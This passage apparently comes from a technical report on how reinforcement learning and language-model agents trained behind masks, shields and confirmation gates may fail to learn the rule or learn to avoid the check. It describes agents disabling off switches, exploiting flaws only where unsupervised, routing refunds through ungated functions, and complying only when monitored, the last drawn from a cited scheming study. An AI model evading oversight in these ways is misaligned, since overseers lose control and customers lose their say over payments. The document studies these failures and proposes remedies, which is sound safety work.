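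Huang and Ontañón were more optimistic. They trained agents with masks in their harvesting game, then tested them without masks. The average return fell from 40 on every map to 33.5 on the smallest, 25.9 on the next, and about 17 on the two largest. They take this as evidence that the agents retain useful behaviour, and stress that they did much better than agents trained with penalties. That comparison means little on the larger maps, because penalties had barely worked there. On the smallest map, the best penalty setting beat the agents whose masks had been removed. Without masks on the second-largest map, the agents spent about 165 of at most 200 steps per game selecting squares they couldn't use.

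*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* reports the worst results. In Craftax, agents trained only with masks scored between 30.4 and 45.6, depending on the type of network. Without the true masks, all of them scored −0.9. In Corridor-5, a much easier door-opening task, the scores fell from 0.9–1.0 to 0.1–0.3. The Corridor-5 result is in some ways more worrying, because every training method had scored close to perfect with masks, and no one could have told from those scores that these agents didn't know when a door could be opened.

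### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what happens after a forbidden action. Huang and Ontañón's game discards an invalid action, so the agent loses a step and tries again. It can waste four steps in five this way and still harvest something. In Snake, one bad move can end the game. An unapproved refund is more like that bad move, because the shop can't discard it after the money has gone.

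The masks also differed in how much they covered. Huang and Ontañón masked only the choice of the unit that acts and the unit it attacks. Their agents could still pick an impossible direction or type of action, so they had to learn part of the game's rules. The Craftax masks covered every action. Measuring how much this matters would require an experiment that varies the mask's coverage within one game.

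The Craftax collapse may also look worse than it is. The paper lists the −0.9 alongside its results for predicted masks, but agents trained only with masks have no trained predictor. If an untrained predictor supplied their masks, part of the collapse would come from it blocking useful actions.

The size of the penalty probably matters most. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained simulated drones to fly a figure of eight while staying within limits on position, speed and tilt. A filter corrected any thrust that would break the limits, and the drone paid for each correction:

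reward = task reward − α · (size of the correction)².

They trained five agents for each value of α and tested them from 100 starting points. A perfect flight scores 250:

| Training | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 |

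Raising α from 1 to 10 takes the drones from failing without the filter to flying just as well without it. With the filter on, the same change lowers the score by about 3 points. A researcher who used only α = 1 would conclude that agents become dependent on their filters, but using only α = 10 would lead to the opposite conclusion. The score at α = 10 without the filter also has a standard deviation of 50, so some of those flights probably went badly.

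The score measures only how closely a drone follows its path, so a drone can score well while breaking the limits. Without the filter, the drones broke the limits at every setting, though less often after training with larger penalties. Similarly, a refund agent could complete as many tasks after its gate is removed as before, but skip the confirmation in some of them.

In the first row of the drone table, agents trained without the filter lost about a tenth of their score when it was added, because they kept proposing actions that the filter corrected. The mismatch therefore does harm whether the filter is added or removed after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots to play against each other, treats it as critical to use the same filter in training and in operation.

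*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) trained 880 agents in 88 configurations with a monitor that could override them. The agents sometimes, but not always, became dependent on the monitor. Punishing agents for violations or for the monitor's interventions worked best, and a well-designed reward generally mattered more than preventing accidents during training.

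Some researchers do not see this gap in learning as a problem. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained with no regard for the filter can perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind, provided that the filter stays on. On this view, the design is meant to leave safety to the filter and the task to the policy. The proof is compatible with all the removal experiments because it concerns agents that keep their filter. Whether it reassures the online shop's operators depends on how sure they are that every consequential action will always pass through the gate.

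### Fading the shield out

A developer who expects to remove the shield one day can do it gradually. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, compared this with sudden removal in six small grid worlds where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Training lasted 5,000 episodes. After the first 1,000, they either switched the shield off or applied it with a probability p that fell from 1 towards 0. The agents kept learning throughout. These are the average numbers of violations:

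| | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |

Even sudden removal left the agents with about half as many violations as those that never had a shield. These agents had another 4,000 episodes to learn from their mistakes, whereas the snakes stopped learning when they lost their shield, so this result only seems to contradict the Snake results. The agents had also already found their way to the goal, which unshielded agents in these worlds rarely manage at first. The figure of 27 makes gradual removal look slightly better than it was, since the shield was still blocking some bad actions while it faded. The drop from 502 to 5 after learning is more convincing.

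Fading lets a few forbidden actions through so that the agent can learn from the consequences. For a shop, the method belongs in a simulation, because at p = 0.9 one in ten premature refunds would otherwise reach a real customer.

A more serious obstacle is that the consequences have to be bad for the agent. In three of Carr and colleagues' six worlds, failure costs 1,000 points. An unapproved refund costs nothing if the reward checks only the final database. With the earlier completion rates, 0.95 without the question and 0.85 with it, a premature refund under a fading gate is worth

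0.85p + 0.95(1 − p) = 0.95 − 0.10p.

This exceeds 0.85 whenever p is below 1, so the agent learns to skip the question as soon as fading begins. A penalty P for each blocked proposal delays the problem. Asking first remains the better choice only while P exceeds 0.10(1 − p)/p, which is 0.1 when the gate is on half the time, 0.9 when p is 0.1, and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The penalty depends on the gate to detect skipped questions, and the gate detects fewer of them as it fades. A shop that wants to fade its gate out therefore needs a reward that counts the refunds that went through without approval. This is possible in a simulation, because the software that fades the gate can record each refund it lets through.

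### Predicting what the mask would forbid

A developer can also keep the mask during training and have the network learn the mask's contents as a second task. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* adds a small output for each action that estimates whether the action is valid in the current state. The true mask supplies the correct answers, and the network minimises

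total loss = PPO loss + λ · prediction loss, with λ = 10.

Both tasks use the same features, so training now pushes the network to distinguish a staircase from a corridor. The correlation between features in valid and invalid states fell to about 0.4. When the true masks are no longer available, the agent builds its own, allowing every action it rates at least 50% likely to be valid.

Most prediction errors do no damage because they concern actions the agent would never choose. The method therefore weights each action a by how far an error would shift the policy:

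weight(a) = π(a) · |log π_true(a) − log π_predicted(a)|,

where π_true is the policy under the true mask and π_predicted the policy under the predicted one. If the agent is about to descend a staircase and the predictor wrongly rules this out, the weight is large. If the predictor is wrong about a tool the agent has no use for, the weight is close to zero.

With the strongest of the three network types, the Craftax scores were:

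| Training | True masks | Predicted masks |
|---|---|---|
| Masks only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Masks and prediction, standard weights | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Masks and prediction, weights as above | 48.8 | 43.2 |

With predicted masks, the agent scored within 2% of the 43.9 scored by an agent trained without any masks. Learning to predict the masks also seems to have helped while the true masks were in place.

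A confirmation gate could supply similar training data with little extra work, since its log already records which proposed refunds it denied and why. A refund agent would learn to predict, from the conversation alone, whether the customer's approval is on record. But this method depends on accurate labels, and recorded confirmations were the least reliable part of LeanGuard in the τ²-bench tests. An agent trained on a gate that records "go on then, what are my options?" as a yes will learn the same mistake. A predicted mask can also introduce errors that checking a stored bit for a valid approval avoids, so it is a fallback for tools without a gate, not a reason to remove an existing one.

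### From games to a confirmation gate

The agents in these experiments started with no knowledge. A language model learns a great deal about consent from text before anyone trains it to issue refunds, and its instructions include the shop's rules. Even without a gate, Bao and colleagues' untrained model usually asked again after an inaudible reply. A collapse like the one in Craftax is therefore unlikely, and a language model is more likely to lose part of a habit it already had.

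Bao and colleagues observed such a loss in a language model under completion pressure, but without a gate. Extending that result to training behind a gate is an inference, and the direction of the effect may depend on how the gate responds. If the gate holds the refund and shows a confirmation screen, the agent never needs to ask, and training favours proposing the refund straight away, as in the replacement example. If the gate denies the call, the agent needs an extra step to ask and resubmit, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the delay lowers the value of the task from 0.85 to about 0.84. This gives the agent a weak incentive to ask first, which disappears if the discount factor is 1 and denied calls carry no penalty.

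The most practical worry is tools that the gate doesn't cover. Suppose the shop adds a function for store credit and forgets to put it behind the gate. An agent that had learned why refunds need approval might also ask before giving store credit. An agent that had learned only that the gate turns premature refunds into questions would have no reason to ask. Results from games suggest the second outcome, because the networks trained with masks didn't represent the difference between permitted and forbidden situations. For language models, this remains an inference from games. Some gates do send the model feedback in words, and in Sankar and colleagues' tests this made agents somewhat less likely to repeat a denied call. But the feedback lasts only for that conversation unless someone trains the model on it.

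The agent may also get no practice at asking questions. If the scaffold writes the confirmation screen, the model never has to decide what to mention, such as the bundle discount a customer loses by returning the charger. No reward depends on the wording, so training can't improve it. HiL-Bench showed that language models can learn to ask better questions about missing information in tasks when a reward measures those questions. The conclusion that a gate keeps this skill from developing follows from how the training works, but the removal experiments didn't test it because their agent controlled a snake and had no questions to ask. A developer can avoid the problem by having the model draft the explanation and the gate add the exact amount and card from the shop's records.

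Finally, ordinary logs don't show what the agent would do without the mask. The log of executed actions contains questions and no premature refunds, whether the unmasked policy would have issued a refund 84% of the time or never. The software can reveal the difference at each step by recording the policy's probabilities before it applies the mask. When a language model's probabilities are unavailable, a gate around the model can still record the proposals it denies. Sankar and colleagues counted unconfirmed database changes this way, though in models that had not trained behind the gate.

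Such records still cover only situations that arise while the gate is on. After an unapproved refund goes through, the conversation continues in a way the agent never saw in training. The Snake agents' results were nearly identical with a shield, so those results could not show how widely the agents would differ without one. To find out whether its agent would ask for approval without the gate, a shop has to run it with the gate off, in a copy of its systems with simulated customers and no real money, and count how often it asks.

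## Do trained policies learn to avoid enforced checkpoints?

An agent that hasn't learned the rule behind its gate does no harm as long as the gate stays in place. It is harder to deal with an agent that learns to work around the gate, because the gate itself gives the agent a reason to do so. In the refund example, the confirmation question lowers the share of completed tasks from 95% to 85%, so the agent would gain from a route that skips it. Whether the agent learns to take such a route depends on the learning algorithm and on what the training log records.

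### The robot that stays out of the rain

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the trip earns nothing. Fetching boxes therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting them. As a result, the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner only meant the shutdowns to keep it dry.

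Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions have no lasting effect on what it learns. Such an agent eventually behaves as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to prevent interruptions or to seek them. Their main idea is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy rather than as an event in the world. They prove that some common algorithms then meet the definition. With minor changes, even an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic computable environment meets a weaker version of it. They left open whether the same is true of policy search, which includes the policy gradient methods used to train language models.

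### Proposed actions and executed actions

Langlois and Everitt turned this idea into a more general model, the modified-action Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process assumes that the environment carries out whatever the policy chooses. The modified version adds a function

P_A(a | π, s),

which gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent has policy π. Without any intervention, this is simply π(a | s). With an action mask, it is zero for forbidden actions and rescaled for the others. With a confirmation gate, it is zero for a refund until the customer has said yes. Because the function takes the whole policy as an input, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects the network's internal activity, or who tests the policy in a simulation before letting it act.

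An agent can respond to such modifications in two ways. It can steer towards situations with less intervention, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch, which Langlois and Everitt call an adversarial state incentive. It can also shape its proposal to avoid triggering the check, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. Suppose the shop's gate covers only refunds above $50 and a customer is owed $80. The agent could steer by talking the customer into a voucher, or shape its proposal by offering $49.

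Either response can arise if the learning algorithm produces a different policy when P_A changes, which not all algorithms do. The agent doesn't need to know about the gate or want anything.

### Why some algorithms ignore interventions

Q-learning and Sarsa, two classic algorithms, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step they move the estimate towards

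r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ the next state and a′ a next action. They differ in their choice of a′, and this matters once something modifies the agent's actions:

- Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate, even if a supervisor would block it.
- Virtual Sarsa draws a′ from the policy's own probabilities, as if the environment would execute it unchanged.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the environment actually executed.

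Direct reward maximisation keeps no such estimates. It tries out whole policies and favours those with the highest total reward, as evolution strategies do. The warehouse robot shows the difference. Suppose the shutdown overrides the robot's decision to carry a box, and ignore discounting:

| Method | Value of going outside | Choice, with sorting worth 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 (the best next action is to carry a box) | Go outside |
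| Virtual Sarsa | 1 (the policy would carry a box) | Go outside |
| Empirical Sarsa | 0.5 (half the time the next action is a shutdown) | Stay inside |
| Reward maximisation | 0.5 (average total reward) | Stay inside |

Langlois and Everitt prove this in general. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the best policy for a world without modification, whatever P_A is. Virtual Sarsa corresponds to the "Safe Sarsa" that Orseau and Armstrong had proposed as a repair.

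The proofs require the environment to execute every action in every state again and again. Orseau and Armstrong therefore make interruptions random at first and certain only in the limit. A strict confirmation gate fails this condition because it never lets an unapproved refund through, so Q-learning would never learn the value of such a refund.

Empirical Sarsa and reward maximisation also differ from each other. Empirical Sarsa takes account of interventions in later steps but ignores them in the current one, so it steers but doesn't shape its proposals. Reward maximisation does both. Langlois and Everitt demonstrated this with an agent that chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real. The reward has a flaw that the agent can exploit in either place. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more. Before real work begins,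 a supervisor runs the policy in the simulation, and if it exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task at a cost of 3. To make sure the agent sees both places, the environment reverses its choice of place 10% of the time. The average rewards in the last column follow from these rules:

| Method | Chosen place | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
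| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Works honestly | Works honestly | 1.8 |

For each algorithm, all 100 training runs ended in the same policy. Q-learning walks into the supervisor every time. Empirical Sarsa moves to the place without oversight. The evolution strategy behaves well where the supervisor looks and nowhere else, which gets it more reward than honest work would. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low scores, because their failures expose the flaw in the reward.

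### The off switch and the whisky

The drawback of an algorithm that ignores interventions is that it also ignores those it should plan for. Langlois and Everitt tested this on adapted versions of two small grid worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In one, the agent loses a point per step and earns 50 for reaching a goal at the end of a corridor. Halfway there, a supervisor has a 50% chance of stopping the agent, which, if stopped, loses points until the episode ends. The agent can take a short detour to press a button that disables the off switch. In the other world, a bottle of whisky stands on the path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards 90% of the agent's actions are random, and it struggles to reach the goal.

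The agent should leave both the button and the whisky alone. None of the algorithms managed this:

| Method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

In both worlds, something overrides the agent's choices. An algorithm that accounts for this avoids the whisky and disables the switch, and one that doesn't does the opposite. Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or a different one (off-policy). Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy but leaves the switch alone.

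A refund agent shouldn't avoid the confirmation gate, but it has to plan for it, or it will tell customers that their money is on its way before they have confirmed anything. Orseau and Armstrong leave a similar case to future work, in which an agent knows that somebody will interrupt it at 2 a.m. every night. The agent should prepare for the interruption without resisting it, and they suspect that this needs a completely different solution. A hand-back point is closer to that nightly interruption than to a sudden press of a red button, because a rule sets in advance when it will come.

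Langlois and Everitt point to one solution that changes the log instead of the algorithm. If the log records the action the drunk agent chose instead of the random step it took, the randomness becomes part of how the world responds to the agent, like slippery ground, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. The designer can choose which action to log for each kind of intervention. This works only if the modification depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it wouldn't work for the supervisor who tests the policy in a simulation.

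### Where the training of language models falls

Langlois and Everitt did not settle how policy gradient methods behave and left a precise account to future work. They tried REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, in one small experiment where the environment tended to execute the action with the lowest probability under the policy. REINFORCE behaved differently from all the other algorithms and scored slightly worse than Q-learning. A confirmation gate is a much simpler modification, and its effect on policy gradient methods can be worked out. The account below is a derivation, not an experimental result.

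Let u be the tool call that the model proposes and a the action that the scaffold executes. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the modified-action process in the same way, with the executed action as a separate variable that stands between the agent's decision and the world. The probability of a whole conversation is then a product over its steps:

P(conversation) = start(s₀) · Π π(uₜ | sₜ) · gate(aₜ | sₜ, uₜ) · world(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

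Training changes only π. Neither the gate's rule nor the customer's behaviour depends on the network's weights, so both drop out when the logarithm of this product is differentiated with respect to the weights. The policy gradient is the average of

G · Σ ∇ log π(uₜ | sₜ),

where G is the return of the conversation. The gate doesn't appear in the formula, but G already contains its cost, because customers who left at the confirmation question lowered it. Following this gradient therefore raises the average reward with the gate in place. This is direct reward maximisation, the objective that leads to both steering and shaping.

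Whether a policy learns to avoid the gate depends on what the training log contains. The text of a language model's tool call normally stays in the training data exactly as the model wrote it, followed by the gate's reply. The gate is then part of the environment's response, as the whisky became when the log recorded the agent's intended actions. Even Q-learning would then learn from the gate's effects, so switching algorithms wouldn't help. Leike and colleagues also list policy gradient methods among those that are not safely interruptible without modification.

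The derivation shows which way training pushes the policy, but not how strongly. Policy gradient methods learn only from what the agent tries. The versions used for language models approximate the formula above, and many also penalise the policy for moving away from the model it started from. If the gate depended on the policy as a whole, as in the simulation experiment, it would not drop out of the gradient, and the argument would fail.

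### Two tools with the same effect

Suppose the shop has a refund function and a price adjustment function, and both can return money to the customer's card. As in the earlier example, using either function without asking first is worth 0.90, after deducting the occasional fine for not asking. The shop now puts the refund function behind a gate but forgets to do the same for the adjustment function. A refund is now worth 0.85, while an adjustment is still worth 0.90.

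If the agent uses adjustments in a share p of cases, its average reward is 0.85 + 0.05p. This is highest at p = 1, so the best policy never uses the gated function. The gate holds every unconfirmed refund, but the agent sends the money out as adjustments instead. The gate's log looks excellent because it records fewer and fewer attempts to issue refunds without asking.

The shift may take a while to become visible. By the formula for the average update in a policy gradient method, the adjustment's score grows in proportion to 0.05 · p(1 − p):

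| Share of adjustments | Average update |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0005 |
| 10% | 0.0045 |
| 50% | 0.0125 |

The push is 25 times stronger at 50% than at 1%. A team that watches only the first part of training could see almost no change and conclude that the gate has no side effects. If the model never tries an adjustment, the shift doesn't start.

Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point limits the shift. With a penalty coefficient β, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of an adjustment by exp(0.05/β). An agent that starts with a 1% chance of an adjustment ends at about 3% if β is 0.05, and at 60% if β is 0.01. The difference in reward between the two functions is small, so a moderate penalty can outweigh it. A shop whose customers hate questions would have a bigger difference and need a stronger penalty, which would also slow the agent's other learning.

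### Gating the payment instead of the function

The simplest remedy is to attach the gate to the action's effect. If every payment to a customer needs confirmation, whichever function requests it, refunds and adjustments are both worth 0.85 and the agent gains nothing by switching. Anthropic applies the same principle in Claude Code by instructing its classifier to judge an action by what it would do in the real world, not by how the command looks.

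This remedy requires every payment to pass through one place, such as the payment service, and complete coverage is as hard to guarantee here as for any other gate. It also makes the shop ask about small adjustments that nobody used to mind.

Even if every payment requires confirmation, the agent can still steer customers toward outcomes that don't. If a voucher for the next order needs no confirmation and closes 88% of cases, it earns more than a refund, which is worth 0.85. The agent then learns to recommend vouchers to customers who wanted a refund. To prevent this, the shop has to either require confirmation for vouchers too or lower their reward when the customer asked for something else.

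### Paying for the pause

Another remedy compensates the agent for the reward it loses to the pause. Orseau and Armstrong credit an earlier version of the idea to Armstrong, who proposed "compensatory rewards" that cancel the bias from an interruption. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) writes that after an interruption, the algorithm should ideally update as if the agent had received exactly the reward it expected.

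The confirmation question lowers the refund agent's reward by 0.10, so the shop could add 0.10 back whenever the gate forces a pause. A gated refund then earns 0.85 + 0.10 = 0.95, more than the 0.90 for an ungated adjustment, so the agent returns to the refund function.

The trouble is that the agent can cause pauses. It might propose the refund in several parts, for example, and collect the credit each time. Suppose each question drives away the same proportion of the remaining customers, so that a share ρ of them stays. With n pauses and a credit c for each one, the refund is worth

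0.95ρⁿ + c(1 + ρ + … + ρⁿ⁻¹).

For the customers assumed so far, ρ is 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89. The credit of 0.10 then makes up exactly for those who leave, however many pauses there are. If customers are more patient than the shop assumed, each further pause brings a profit:

| Customers | One pause | Two pauses | Five pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Half as many leave | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
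| Nobody leaves | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.45 |

The last row is the most likely in training, because simulated customers tend to answer every question. An agent trained with them would learn to ask five times, and real customers would then leave.

Even in the first row, the agent is only indifferent to extra questions. A credit of 0.07 would be safer, because one pause is then worth 0.92, which still beats the adjustment, and two are worth only 0.89. Any credit between 0.05 and 0.10 makes one pause worth more than either the adjustment or two pauses, but this range shifts with customers' patience, much as the break-even penalty for skipped questions did. Yudkowsky's version would instead calculate the credit for each conversation from the reward the agent expected. That expectation is an estimate, and where it is too high, the agent once more gains reward by pausing.

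Limiting the number of credits is more robust. In training, the software compares the final database with the expected one, so it can identify which tasks call for a refund. It can then give one credit per task, only where a refund was due. The shop should also give the credit when the agent asks without being forced to. Otherwise, the agent gets 0.95 for running into the gate and 0.85 for asking first, so the credit trains it not to ask first.

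### Leaving interventions out of the update

If the agent learns to avoid the gate because gated conversations earn less reward, the developer could exclude those conversations from training. But Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce its own bias.

Suppose half of the agent's conversations end in a gated refund with a reward of 0.85, a quarter end in an adjustment with a reward of 0.90, and a quarter end in nothing useful, with a reward of 0.20. If the developer removes the gated conversations from the update, the remaining ones have an average reward of 0.55. Adjustments beat this average by 0.35, so training makes them more likely. Refunds earn nearly as much reward but get no credit because they are left out of the update, so the agent still shifts from refunds to adjustments.

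Switching off learning only during the interruption leaves a similar gap. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) considers a robot that doesn't learn while somebody is pressing its kill switch. The robot can still try actions that happen to make an interruption less likely and learn that they lead to longer runs and more reward, even if it has no information about the switch.

Leaving out interventions also reduces the policy's skill. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) models an intervention as a mixture in which a fixed intervention policy acts with probability g(s) in state s, and the learned policy acts otherwise. Only steps without an intervention provide a learning signal in the resulting policy gradient. The policy can therefore stay unreliable in the states where interventions are frequent, which for the refund agent are the conversations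 about refunds. The same loss of learning occurred in the shield experiments, but here the developer would cause it deliberately.

Leike and colleagues mention a better version of the remedy, which continues the interrupted episode in a simulation. In training, a simulated customer would approve every correct refund at once. The gated function would then be worth 0.95 and the ungated one 0.90. But the agent would get no practice with customers who hesitate, refuse or change their minds, so the developer would have to teach it to handle them separately.

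Gating the effect should come first because it is the only one of the three remedies that doesn't depend on an estimate of how customers behave. A capped credit can then reduce the remaining incentive to steer.

### Training an agent not to get blocked

A developer might also penalise the agent for every blocked call, as with the premature refunds discussed earlier. If the penalty is the main signal, the agent can avoid it by never making a call that could be blocked. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows this with a simulated lunar lander that a supervisor stops whenever it descends too fast near the ground. A lander that learns only to avoid these stops never goes near the ground.

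Their explanation is geometric. Let d(s, a) be the share of its time that an agent spends taking action a in state s, and φ(s, a) the probability that the supervisor then intervenes. The overall rate of interventions is

Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a).

The possible values of d form a polytope, and the intervention rate is linear in d, so the policies with the fewest interventions form one of its faces, edges or corners. If the supervisor stops every action except the best one, this set is a single point, and avoiding interventions is the same as doing the task well. If the supervisor reacts to only one kind of mistake, the set is large and includes many useless policies.

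A confirmation gate reacts to one kind of mistake, so an agent can avoid triggering it by never offering a refund or by always asking first. Pronovost and colleagues choose between such policies by favouring those close to the agent's original policy, which already reflected some knowledge of the task. They give a reward of −1 for each intervention and subtract a penalty for departing from that policy. This improved the policy across a range of supervisors, most clearly when interventions were rare or gave little information about the right action. For the shop, this means a penalty for blocked calls should always come with a reward for finished refunds, or with a strong penalty for departing from a model that already handles refunds sensibly.

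### Adaptation or avoidance?

Developers usually want an agent to change course after a denial, so doing so isn't necessarily a sign that the agent is avoiding the gate. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, Claude is told to look for a safer path and not to route around the block. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data. It chose a role with full administrative control, and the classifier blocked the action. In this and two similar incidents, Claude then found a safer way or checked with the user.

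Sankar and colleagues tested denials that came with an explanation, and these helped four of their five models. Such denials encourage the same kind of change. An agent that reads "no confirmation on record" and then asks the customer has adapted to the gate as intended.

The difference lies in what happens to the user's decision. After the gate has refused an unconfirmed refund, the agent might do any of the following:

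| Next step | Does the customer still decide about the money? | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the customer and submit the refund again | Yes | Compliance |
| Prepare the refund for the customer to confirm later | Yes | Harmless adaptation |
| Recommend a voucher instead | Partly | Depends on the reason |
| Pay through a function without a gate | No | Avoidance |

One conversation can't show whether the third row is avoidance, because a voucher is sometimes the better offer. But if training with the gate in place leads the agent to recommend more vouchers to the same kinds of customer, the gate is probably the reason. Counting denied calls would miss this, because vouchers and adjustments never reach the gate. A shop has to count how much money and how many cases leave by each route, before and after training.

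The timing of the change also matters. If an agent tries another function after a denial, it may be improvising within that conversation, and a clearer message might stop it. But if it uses the other function without ever trying the gated one, it probably learned to do so in training.

### The evidence so far

For reinforcement learning agents, the off-switch and simulation experiments provide direct evidence, though only from very small environments. Langlois and Everitt also cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent trained behind a learned filter came to propose actions that fooled the filter. Training shaped the agent's proposals in this way without anyone intending it.

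Developers have reported related behaviour in current language models. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a technical restriction, while a newer one, built to work for long periods, often kept trying and sometimes got past it. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised, and attributes them to Claude being too eager to solve the user's problem.

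These reports show that capable agents sometimes work around barriers, but not that training behind a barrier taught them to. OpenAI's newer model differed from its predecessors in several ways, including how long it could keep working. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and that training this ability kept the model within bounds for longer. A model may therefore break a restriction because it has forgotten it, without any incentive to do so. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the boundary between failing to follow instructions and deliberately evading a constraint has been little studied.

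Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) report the closest controlled experiment in *Training Natural Schemers*. They first gave Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, the goal of helping as many people as possible over time, a view of rules as a means to an end, and an understanding of how oversight works. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in three settings where a company rule made it less helpful, such as a rule to recommend an expensive plan to customers who needed only the free one. They rewarded both the quality of its work and its compliance with the rule. A monitor was present in every training episode, and the model could find this out.

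The researchers measured how much more often the model followed the rule with a monitor than without one. In the sales setting, this gap grew from 10 to 95 percentage points during training. In the other two settings, it grew from 1 to 61 and from 18 to 43. The reward never favoured this behaviour. Every training episode was monitored, so a model that complied only when monitored earned the same reward as one that always complied. Training behind a gate that is always on likewise fails to distinguish an agent that respects the customer's decision from one that respects it only where a gate enforces it.

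However, a control model given the same reinforcement learning but not the implanted traits showed no such dependence in two of the three settings. It showed some in the third, but there it mostly seemed to follow the rule for its own sake. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues conclude that the traits caused the dependence and that reinforcement learning amplified what was already there. But the control had also received much less training before reinforcement learning, so the content of the traits may not explain the whole difference.

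The experiment also used a monitor, which let the model break the rule and be penalized, whereas a gate would have made breaking it impossible. The researchers decided which sessions had a monitor, so the model, unlike the refund agent, never had to choose between a checked route and an unchecked one. None of these studies trained the same language model with and without a confirmation gate and compared the routes it took afterwards. The claim that language models learn to avoid gates therefore rests on the derivation, experiments in small artificial worlds, and incidents with several possible causes.

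## How does a trained habit of checking in compare?

An agent that asks unprompted has no gate to work around, and it might ask before an action nobody thought to gate. Researchers have had some success training language models to ask. But most of this work teaches models to clarify what the user means, and the refund agent mainly needs to ask whether it may go ahead.

### Two reasons to ask

If a customer with two orders writes "refund my order", the agent has to ask for clarification because it doesn't know which order the customer means. If a customer writes "refund the $80 headphones to my Visa card", the request is clear, but the agent still has to ask for permission because the shop's rules require a yes before any money moves.

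Training methods that reward an agent for getting useful answers can work well for clarification and badly for permission, because clarification usually changes what the agent does next and permission rarely does. Most customers say yes when asked for permission, but asking leaves the decision with them.

### Rewarding clarification

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a training method with one reward for when to ask and another for how. In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. One model was prompted to ask questions but not trained to. It requested "more context", got the original question back and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

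The reward for when to ask relies on labels that mark each training question as clear or unclear:

| | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

The table tilts the model towards asking because not asking about a clear request earns zero rather than a positive reward. If a request has a probability p of being unclear, asking earns 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) on average and not asking earns −0.3p, so asking is better whenever p is above one third. If not asking about a clear request earned +0.3, asking would be better only when p is above one half. The training algorithm removes part of this tilt by rescaling rewards within each group of attempts.

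The reward for how to ask measures how much the user's reply helps. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the reply in the conversation and once with the reply deleted:

gain = log P(correct answer | with reply) − log P(correct answer | without reply).

Li and colleagues limit this gain to between −0.5 and 2, then multiply it by 0.3 to get the reward. If the reply "2019" raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39, and the reward is 0.42. A vague question that makes users repeat themselves gets a reward near zero. The copy has to stay frozen because when the model in training scored its own questions, it ended up asking about only 23.3% of unclear requests.

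Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and tested it on 1,952 questions about financial tables. The answer score measures how far the words of the final answer overlap with the correct one, from 0 to 1:

| Rewards besides the answer score | Asks if unclear | Asks if clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| When to ask only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
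| How to ask only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

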